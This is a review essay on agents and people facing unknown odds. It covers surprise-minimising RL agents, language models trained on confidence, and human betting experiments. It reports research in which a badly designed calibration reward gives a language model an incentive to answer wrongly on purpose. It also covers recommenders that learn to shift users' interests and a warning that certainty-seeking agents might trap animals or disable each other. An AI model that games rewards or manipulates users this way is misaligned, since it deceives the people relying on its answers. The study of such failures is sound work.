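The *free energy principle*, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their long-term surprise low. Critics have objected that an agent that cared only about avoiding surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, while people and animals plainly do more than that.

Berseth and colleagues answer that the real world rarely provides such a room ready-made. Weather, other creatures and decay keep disturbing any quiet place, so an agent that wants one has to build and maintain it. They give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. Building the shelter exposes the robot to new experiences, but life inside is more predictable than outside.

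That answer fails wherever a quiet corner already exists. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, put SMiRL in a simulated building where some rooms were empty and others had flashing lights. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Their mathematics shows that this wasn't just a failure of training. If every observation reveals which state the agent is in, then

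$$H(\text{observations}) = H(\text{states}) + \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{observation} \mid \text{state})\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term on the right measures how much the agent moves around, and the second is the average noise in the places it visits. Settling for good in the least noisy state makes both terms as small as possible. Fickinger and colleagues define a "dark room" as exactly such a state, so hiding there is the best an agent with this reward can do.

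A second reply is that agents may start out with expectations. A dark room is surprising to an agent that expects daylight and company. Berseth and colleagues gave SMiRL expectations by loading its memory with pictures of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, and it arranged its pieces to resemble the pattern. This answers the objection, but the built-in expectations now function as a goal, and the dislike of surprise alone no longer explains what the agent will do.

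Fickinger and colleagues' own solution was to have two competing policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy tries to minimise surprise, and the Explore policy tries to leave the agent wherever Control will be most surprised. In a test with a quiet room and a noisy one, Control first learned to walk to the quiet room. Explore then learned to walk back and stand as far from the door as possible. In response, Control used its first turn to lock the agent inside the quiet room, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

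The two-policy agent also visited all four rooms of the simulated building, unlike SMiRL. However, Fickinger and colleagues compared the best three of six runs for each method, so their results reflect each method's best performance rather than its usual performance. SMiRL wasn't always passive. In a version with a switch that stopped the lights from flashing, it pressed the switch about as often as the standard two-policy agent did.

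Of these experiments, the locked-door example comes closest to worst-case planning, because Control has to prepare for the worst starting point that Explore can find. Facing an opponent led the agent to intervene in its environment instead of retreating. But Control is still rewarded only for making its observations predictable, and Explore can only move the body to places within reach. The experiment also doesn't vary the agent's attitude to unknown odds.

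### Hiding, watching or stopping

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprising observations by looking away. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues compared rewarding predictable observations with other ways of valuing certainty. They describe an agent outdoors with a goat that wanders out of view. An agent rewarded for predictable observations will go somewhere the goat isn't. One rewarded for knowing where the goat is will follow it and watch. One rewarded for keeping its beliefs the same will find the goat and build a fence around it.

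One experiment used a world with an empty room and a room of moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can stop a particle permanently by tagging it.

| What earns reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | Often hides in the empty room |
| Information about the current state of the world | Finds the particles and watches them |
| Stable beliefs about the world, including the parts out of view | Finds the particles and stops them |

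These correspond closely to staying with the familiar, probing and intervening. The agent in the last row, named IC2, earns the reward

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q_t) = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log \bar q_t - \log q_t\right],$$

where $q_t$ is its current belief about the state of the world and $\bar q_t$ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The first term in the bracket rewards familiar beliefs. The second is a bonus for being unsure at the moment, which encourages the agent to explore and perhaps find a better way to keep its world stable. A separate exploring policy also collects data for the agent's model of the world. Without good data, the agent might never learn that the particles exist, and it would then have no reason to look for them.

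Rhinehart and colleagues found the same pattern in two three-dimensional worlds, using three training runs per method and 50 test episodes per run. IC2 located a bouncing box and froze it, and it shot approaching monsters before they could add to the disorder. The information seeker kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view because the monster's movements were hard to predict and so kept giving it information. An agent rewarded for both stability and information often trapped the box against a wall without freezing it. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect it left the box room to move because the movement still gave it information.

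They also warn about using such agents near living things. An agent with IC2's reward might trap or destroy animals to stop them from moving unpredictably, unless it judged that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more. Several such robots in one place would probably try to disable each other.

Of these experiments, this one separates the three responses most clearly, because it changes what the agent values while keeping the world the same. It shows that a programmer who asks for "less uncertainty" could get any of the three, depending on how the request is written. But each agent maximises an average under a model it has learned, and none considers a worst case, so we can't infer from the comparison which response a maximin agent would choose.

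### When people are the source of surprise

Other people's habits are among the things an agent may find hard to predict. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, studied a program that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who then shift their energy use to the cheaper hours. Its reward is

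$$r = r_{\text{energy}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}},$$

where the first term reflects the building's energy costs and the second is higher when the workers' hour-by-hour use resembles that of earlier days. The penalty for surprise therefore favours prices that lead people into steady habits.

Arnold and colleagues tested this only on simulated workers, as preparation for a proposed experiment in a real office building. With the surprise term weighted at $\alpha = 0.12$, the program learned its task in about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the term. Both versions earned the same energy reward in the end, but energy use varied less from day to day with the surprise term. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, and weights of 0.25 or more led to worse results than no surprise term, perhaps because the program explored too little.

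The simulated workers moved much of their energy use to just before the expensive hours, creating large peaks that would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. The surprise term can't prevent this, because a peak at the same hour every day is predictable. Arnold and colleagues attribute the peaks to the simulation and the energy reward, which don't account for the harm they would do. In any case, the program has a single estimate of how people behave and no aversion to unknown odds. Real workers might also respond to the prices in ways that the simulation doesn't include.

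Even a program that is only meant to predict people, unlike the pricing program, can benefit from influencing them, as the earlier analysis of steering showed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examined when a program learns to exploit this. In their simplest test, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A prediction of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A program that counts future errors therefore gains from this prediction if that variance is above about 0.25.

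Programs didn't learn this trick through ordinary training, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error. But this could change when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to make its own future easier gets better scores later, so selection can favour it even though nobody has changed the measure of success. In a simulation of news recommendations, programs trained this way also changed users' interests sooner, faster and further.

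Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. These experiments concern prediction error, not ambiguity aversion, but they show that a seemingly unrelated detail of a predictor's training can affect whether it takes control.

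### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model can also earn reward for certainty, though usually about its own answers rather than its surroundings. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that reinforces a model's high-confidence outputs without telling it which answers are correct. The models reasoned better after this training.

Rewarding a language model for confidence can improve its accuracy because its favourite answer is often right. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each of ten questions. It picks the right one 60 percent of the time on seven questions and 40 percent of the time on the other three, so it averages 54 percent. If training makes it always give its favourite answer, it gets seven questions right, or 70 percent. But if its favourite is right on only three questions, the same training lowers its accuracy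 from 46 to 30 percent. In the language-model version of the dark room, a model would give one fixed answer to every question with complete certainty, which would get the highest possible reward for confidence while its accuracy collapsed. The method relies on the model being fairly accurate to begin with and on training that doesn't push it too far.

Other developers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward of this kind can create an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the model can then accurately state very low confidence in its answer.

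For example, suppose a model earns $b$ points for a right answer and loses the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a probability $p$ of being right and says so, its expected reward is

$$b\,p - p(1-p).$$

If the model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it earns zero. An honest attempt earns more on average only if $p$, the chance of being right, is greater than $1-b$. With $b = 0.5$, the model therefore scores higher by giving a wrong answer to every question where $p$ is below one half, while with $b = 1$ an honest attempt is never worse. Tan and colleagues found that this selective cheating can arise on practical datasets, and that schemes designed to remove the incentive resist it.

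A model can become more confident even when its training doesn't reward confidence. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary reward training also concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, which raises its reward but makes its answers less varied. The model assigns less probability to alternative answers without changing the world or necessarily learning anything about it. None of this work tests ambiguity aversion.

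### Agents trained to avoid unknown odds

Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments test ambiguity aversion more directly than the others described here. They first trained 20 programs to choose between urns of red, white and green marbles with known payoffs. When marbles of a new colour appeared, the programs' estimates of their value differed, and the differences grew with the number of such marbles. The researchers then trained another program to choose between urns using the 20 programs' estimates. Some of these urns contained blue marbles, which the original 20 had not been trained on.

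If the blue marbles lost the agent points, it learned to treat disagreement as a bad sign. When tested with yellow marbles, which were new to every program, it mostly chose the urn with known contents. If the blue marbles had earned it many points, it tended to choose the unfamiliar urn. The same thing happened in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles. Agents with bad experiences of novelty picked up fewer of the new grey marbles. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because avoiding the grey ones made the green ones harder to reach.

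These agents learned their aversion from experience rather than by calculating a worst case. In a version with 20 successive choices and hidden contents, they could learn about an urn by drawing from it, so they could either stay with one urn or probe the other. After sampling the known urn first, the averse agents mostly kept drawing from it when the other contained new marbles. But no action could change an urn's contents, so the experiment can't show whether averse agents would give up reward to gain control.

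A direct test would vary both the agent's aversion and the control available to it. Using the earlier example of a delivery route with an unknown delay, researchers could train some agents to plan for the worst delay and others to plan for the average. They could then let both groups buy the repair, first when there is only one route and then when there is also a second route with a short, known delay. Maximin predicts that the averse agents will pay more than the others in the first case and less in the second. If they paid more in both cases, they would be showing a preference for control that maximin doesn't explain.

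## Experiments with people who face unknown odds

The people Ellsberg questioned could avoid the unknown urn, but they couldn't investigate it or change what was in it. Later experiments let people learn about unknown odds, or choose whether their winnings would depend on their own performance. Many participants passed up a free chance to learn by trying an unfamiliar option, but others paid for information when they could get it separately. The evidence on control is weaker, because nobody in these experiments could make an outcome less variable.

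### Passing up a chance to learn

Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, had 99 students at Tilburg University bet on the colour of a poker chip, with ten euros for a correct guess. One bag held five red and five black chips. Each student filled the other by drawing ten chips blindfolded from a box with equal numbers of both colours. Of the 31 students who made a single bet, only 7 chose the bag with the unknown mix.

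The other 68 students bet twice on the same bag. They returned the first chip before the second draw and could change their colour between bets. This gave the unknown bag an advantage, because the first chip was a clue to what the bag held. Betting on the colour just drawn from it wins the second bet 54.5 percent of the time. For about half of these students, both bags held four chips instead of ten, which raises the figure to 62 percent. Even so, 45 of the 68 students (66 percent) chose the known bag.

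Fewer students chose the unknown bag when they could learn more from it, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been weighing the value of learning against a dislike of unknown odds. The clue adds 1.20 euros to expected winnings with four chips and only 0.45 with ten, but 29 percent chose the unknown bag with four chips and 39 percent with ten. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much. Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag, 9 then bet against the evidence from the first chip, which is hard to explain by ambiguity aversion. They behaved as if a colour that had just come up was less likely to come up again, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

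To test whether the students had failed to notice that they could learn, Trautmann and Zeckhauser had 47 others draw a chip from each bag and guess what the bags contained before placing a single bet. Still, 64 percent chose the known bag, including 23 of the 35 who had correctly guessed that the colour they drew was in the majority. Some gave a reason close to maximin, saying that drawing one red chip proved only that the unknown bag held at least one, while the known bag certainly held five.

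### Does maximin recommend the known bag?

Maximin allows a student to choose the unknown bag in the two-bet version. Suppose the student picks the first colour by coin toss, then bets on whichever colour was drawn. This strategy earns ten euros on average if the bag is evenly split, the same as the known bag, and more with any other mix. The unknown bag therefore guarantees the same average earnings as the known one, and a maximin student who broke ties by comparing the better cases would choose it.

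But people who show Ellsberg's pattern evidently don't hedge in this way, since a coin toss would remove the ambiguity from his first urn too. A student who always starts with red and then follows the evidence is guaranteed an average of only 8.80 euros from the ten-chip bag. The worst case is a bag with two or three red chips. Under maximin, the known bag is therefore the better choice for that student.

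A further experiment changed the possible contents of the unknown bag. Thirty-two students could bet twice, for five euros each time, on either a white bag with one red and one black marble or a blue bag with two marbles of the same unknown colour. Seeing the first draw from the blue bag guaranteed that they could win the second bet. This time 75 percent chose the blue bag. Even a student who expected to lose the first bet would get five euros from it, equal to the average winnings from the white bag.

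The same students then faced the four-chip task, and only 31 percent chose the unknown bag. Trautmann and Zeckhauser conclude that most failed to carry the lesson over. Maximin would also predict this change for people who don't hedge, because the four-chip bag may be evenly split, which would make the first draw useless. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the blue bag's advantage was also much easier to see.

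Using any of these results to study ambiguity is a problem because the students knew how many chips of each colour were in the box. In principle, a student could have calculated the odds for every possible mix in the unknown bag, and would then have faced only risk.

### Paying to learn the odds

Trautmann and Zeckhauser also asked 43 people how much prize money they would give up to see a sample. They could guess the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of four whose colours they didn't know, for a prize of 20 euros, or see one marble first and play for a smaller prize. Seeing a marble raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 62 percent, so someone who cares only about average winnings should accept any prize above 16.20 euros. On average, people would accept a prize as low as 14.08 euros, so they overpaid for the information.

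The answers varied widely, though. Twenty people named a figure within about two euros of the right one, 8 were too reluctant to buy, and 15 were too eager. The eager group would accept 9.07 euros on average, a bad deal even if the sample had revealed the answer for certain. More than half of them then planned to ignore the marble they saw or to bet against it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that people may not have understood the pricing procedure.

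Under maximin, a person could be willing to give up none of the prize to see a sample, or almost all of it. Someone who bets by coin toss already has an even chance of winning, and the sample doesn't help them if the bag is evenly split, so they would give up nothing. Someone who would always bet on red without a sample might have no chance of winning, so they would accept almost any reduction in the prize to see one.

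Anderson (2012) gave subjects six bandit problems with two options each. For each problem, he asked for a *Gittins index*, the sure payment per round that a person would find exactly as attractive as starting with an option and being free to switch to the payment later. He also asked how much they would pay to learn an option's true average. Their indexes were lower than the best possible answers, and the amounts they would pay for information were higher.

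An invented example shows how ambiguity aversion can do both. A familiar option pays 1 in each of ten rounds. An unfamiliar option pays either 2 every round or nothing, and trying it once reveals which. When planning, a person assumes some probability that the unfamiliar option is the good kind. The table shows how that probability affects the index and the most the person would pay to learn the answer before starting.

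| Chance planned for | Index | Price of information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (neutral) | 1.82 | 0.50 |
| 30% (range of 30–70%) | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| 0% (any chance possible) | 0 | 0 |

The person in the second row expects to waste the first round more often, so they value trying less and being told more. In the last row, the safe option makes information worthless, as in the earlier maximin examples. Anderson's results therefore fit moderate aversion better than full maximin, at least where one option is familiar.

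These experiments don't prove that ambiguity aversion caused the results. In his dissertation, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) reports that impatience and risk aversion don't fit the results. But ambiguity aversion predicts that people's errors will change with small changes in an option's mean and variance, and the errors changed only with the number of rounds. He suspects that mental shortcuts also played a part. Using an index assumes that people can value each option separately. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) shows that some ambiguity-averse agents can do this, provided their doubts about one option aren't linked to their doubts about another.

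*Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment* first measured people's attitudes to ambiguity and risk, then gave them a separate game in which they could explore further or exploit what they already knew. Their attitudes to ambiguity predicted how they played, but their attitudes to risk didn't.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always make people want information. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, found that some people avoid information even when it is truthful and unambiguous, and that this avoidance is associated with ambiguity aversion. The earlier example of updating on Ellsberg's second urn suggests a reason. News that leaves some odds unknown can lead an agent to make a switch that halves its original guarantee, so an agent that can't commit to its first bet may pay not to hear the news. Anderson offered to reveal an option's true average, which leaves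 no such ambiguity, so the two findings needn't conflict.

### Buying evidence by the second

*Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (Georgalos and Hey, 2019) tested the sampling model from Epstein and Ji's *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 rounds. In every round, they could bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 blue tokens, or on one with an uneven split. They knew the size of the split, such as 65 to 35, but not which color was more common. The prize was ten pounds. Before betting, they could watch a noisy signal of the more common color for 2 or 4 pence a second, depending on their group.

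People bought information in 64 percent of rounds. The unknown bag was never evenly split, so the signal was useful in both possible cases, and even a maximin planner could have reason to buy it. The signal also let people learn without first betting on the unknown bag. Either feature, or some other difference between the experiments, may explain why these participants were keener to learn than the students who bet twice.

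When people bought no information, they chose the known bag 74 percent of the time. The model predicts this choice for the most ambiguity-averse people, who by a fairly loose measure made up 12 percent of the 114 participants. But when people bought the signal, they still chose the known bag in 14 percent of rounds, although the model predicts they never would. They did this more than twice as often when the imbalance was small, perhaps because they mistook a weak signal for noise.

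The model also correctly predicts that people will wait for stronger evidence when the imbalance and the noise are both larger. It predicts that people will watch for less time when the price of watching is higher, but this held only with the larger imbalance, where they watched for 17.8 seconds on average at the low price and 14.5 at the high one. With the smaller imbalance, they watched for longer at the high price, 14.9 seconds against 9.7. These were different groups of people, but the difference in how much evidence they waited for was too large to attribute to chance.

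In *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, a later abstract about the experiment, Forster, Georgalos and Hey describe the choices as in line with the model. That seems generous given the result on cost and the 14 percent. When Georgalos and Hey allowed for two types of people, they classed 53 percent as following the ambiguity model and 47 percent as ordinary Bayesians. This shows only which of the two models fits each person better, and both may fit poorly. Because a computer picked the direction at random each round, people who assumed an even chance again faced only risk.

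Most models of sampling also assume that evidence changes a person's beliefs but not their attitude to ambiguity. *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation* (2025) measured beliefs and attitudes separately after different numbers of draws from an urn. As people saw more draws, their attitudes moved towards neutrality. If attitudes do shift this way, a model that keeps them fixed will tend to overestimate how cautious people remain once they have started to learn.

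### Betting on what one knows

In Ellsberg's examples, people know nothing about the unknown urn. Most real bets concern things people know something about, and in those bets they often prefer vague odds to clear ones. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) had 55 students answer general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The students then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery with the same chance of winning. Ambiguity-averse students should prefer the lottery at every level of confidence, because its odds are exact.

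People preferred a lottery with matching odds to a bet on their own answer only when they felt unsure of that answer. Among students playing for money, 29 percent of choices favoured their own answer when they put its chance of being right at 50 percent or less, compared with 55 percent when they put it at 75 percent or more. Heath and Tversky's *competence hypothesis* is that people like to bet where they feel knowledgeable. They suggest that experts can take credit for a win and blame a loss on bad luck, while novices get little credit for winning and look ignorant after losing.

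In another of their experiments, 23 students who knew about either football or politics, but not both, ranked bets on both subjects against matched lotteries. They generally put their own subject first, the lottery second and the other subject last. This preference would have lowered their chance of winning, because they were most overconfident about the subject they knew best. Bets on that subject would have won 60 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the lotteries.

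In a final test, nobody estimated any odds, so overconfidence can't explain the result. Heath and Tversky asked 68 students to price bets that paid 15 dollars. Some students priced a bet that a certain distance was above a given figure, and others priced a bet that it was below. One of the two bets must win, so their prices should average 7.50 dollars. Students offered an average of 7.12 dollars for familiar distances, such as New York to San Francisco, and 5.96 for unfamiliar ones, such as Beijing to Bangkok.

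These students had no control over distances or football results, so the experiments show that people like to feel competent but don't test intervention. They do suggest that dislike of unknown odds depends heavily on the setting. Fox and Tversky (1995) found in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* that this dislike seems to disappear when people judge an unknown bet without a clearer one beside it. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that somebody else may know what the urn contains in a typical Ellsberg experiment. When Chen removed that difference in knowledge but kept the odds unknown, people preferred the ambiguous bet.

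The maximin formula does not include who else knows the odds or which other bets are shown. The delivery robot would value the short route the same way whether or not the caretaker knew how often the gate was shut, but a person might value it differently. So a result about human ambiguity aversion may not apply to a program that plans for the worst case.

### Paying to decide for oneself

Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, tried to separate a liking for control from a dislike of ambiguity. They offered 153 students a game of chance and two quiz games, one of which had much vaguer odds because of how its questions were drawn. Of the students, 58 percent chose the clearer quiz, 26 percent the vaguer quiz and 16 percent the game of chance. In a second experiment, 63 percent of 250 students chose to be judged on their spelling over a game of chance.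 Most of them preferred to compete against the average of all earlier players rather than one unknown player.

Klein and colleagues conclude that people want both skill-based games and clear odds, but the games may not have seemed equally easy to win. Students who expected to do well at spelling were more likely to choose a spelling game, as they might have done even if they didn't care about control.

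Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, dealt with this by asking people how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. Each person chose between a bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly and a bet that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Given the chances they stated, people would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average person was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to bet on themselves. For example, someone who rates their own chance at 60 percent and their partner's at 66 percent gives up about 9 percent of expected earnings by betting on themselves.

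People will also pay to keep control when they stand to lose money, though a sizeable minority would rather not choose. Meemann found in *On the economic value of decision rights* that the value people put on deciding for themselves depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they face gains or losses. This value was higher among people who said they valued self-determination.

Some of this premium may reflect ambiguity aversion. Most people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they may be more confident in their estimate of their own chances even when the two estimates are equal. A bet on oneself would then be both more controllable and less ambiguous, and Owens and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of control from that of ambiguity.

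Choosing for oneself does not by itself make outcomes less variable. A quiz bet with a 60 percent chance of winning is equally risky whoever answers the question. To intervene, a person would have to change the odds, for instance by paying to replace hard questions with easy ones. None of these experiments let people buy that kind of control, and none offered the same people avoidance, information and control at stated prices.

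Georgalos and Hey's design comes closest, since it already includes a bag with known odds and a signal that participants can buy. Suppose participants could also pay to ensure that the unknown bag was the one with 65 red tokens, and could bet only on red. With no other bag available, a maximin planner would pay up to 3 pounds for this, and an expected-value planner who thought the bag equally likely to favour or disfavour red would pay up to 1.50. With the 50–50 bag also available, both would pay up to 1.50. Learning whether the unknown bag favoured red would then be worth 75 pence to the expected-value planner and nothing to the maximin planner.
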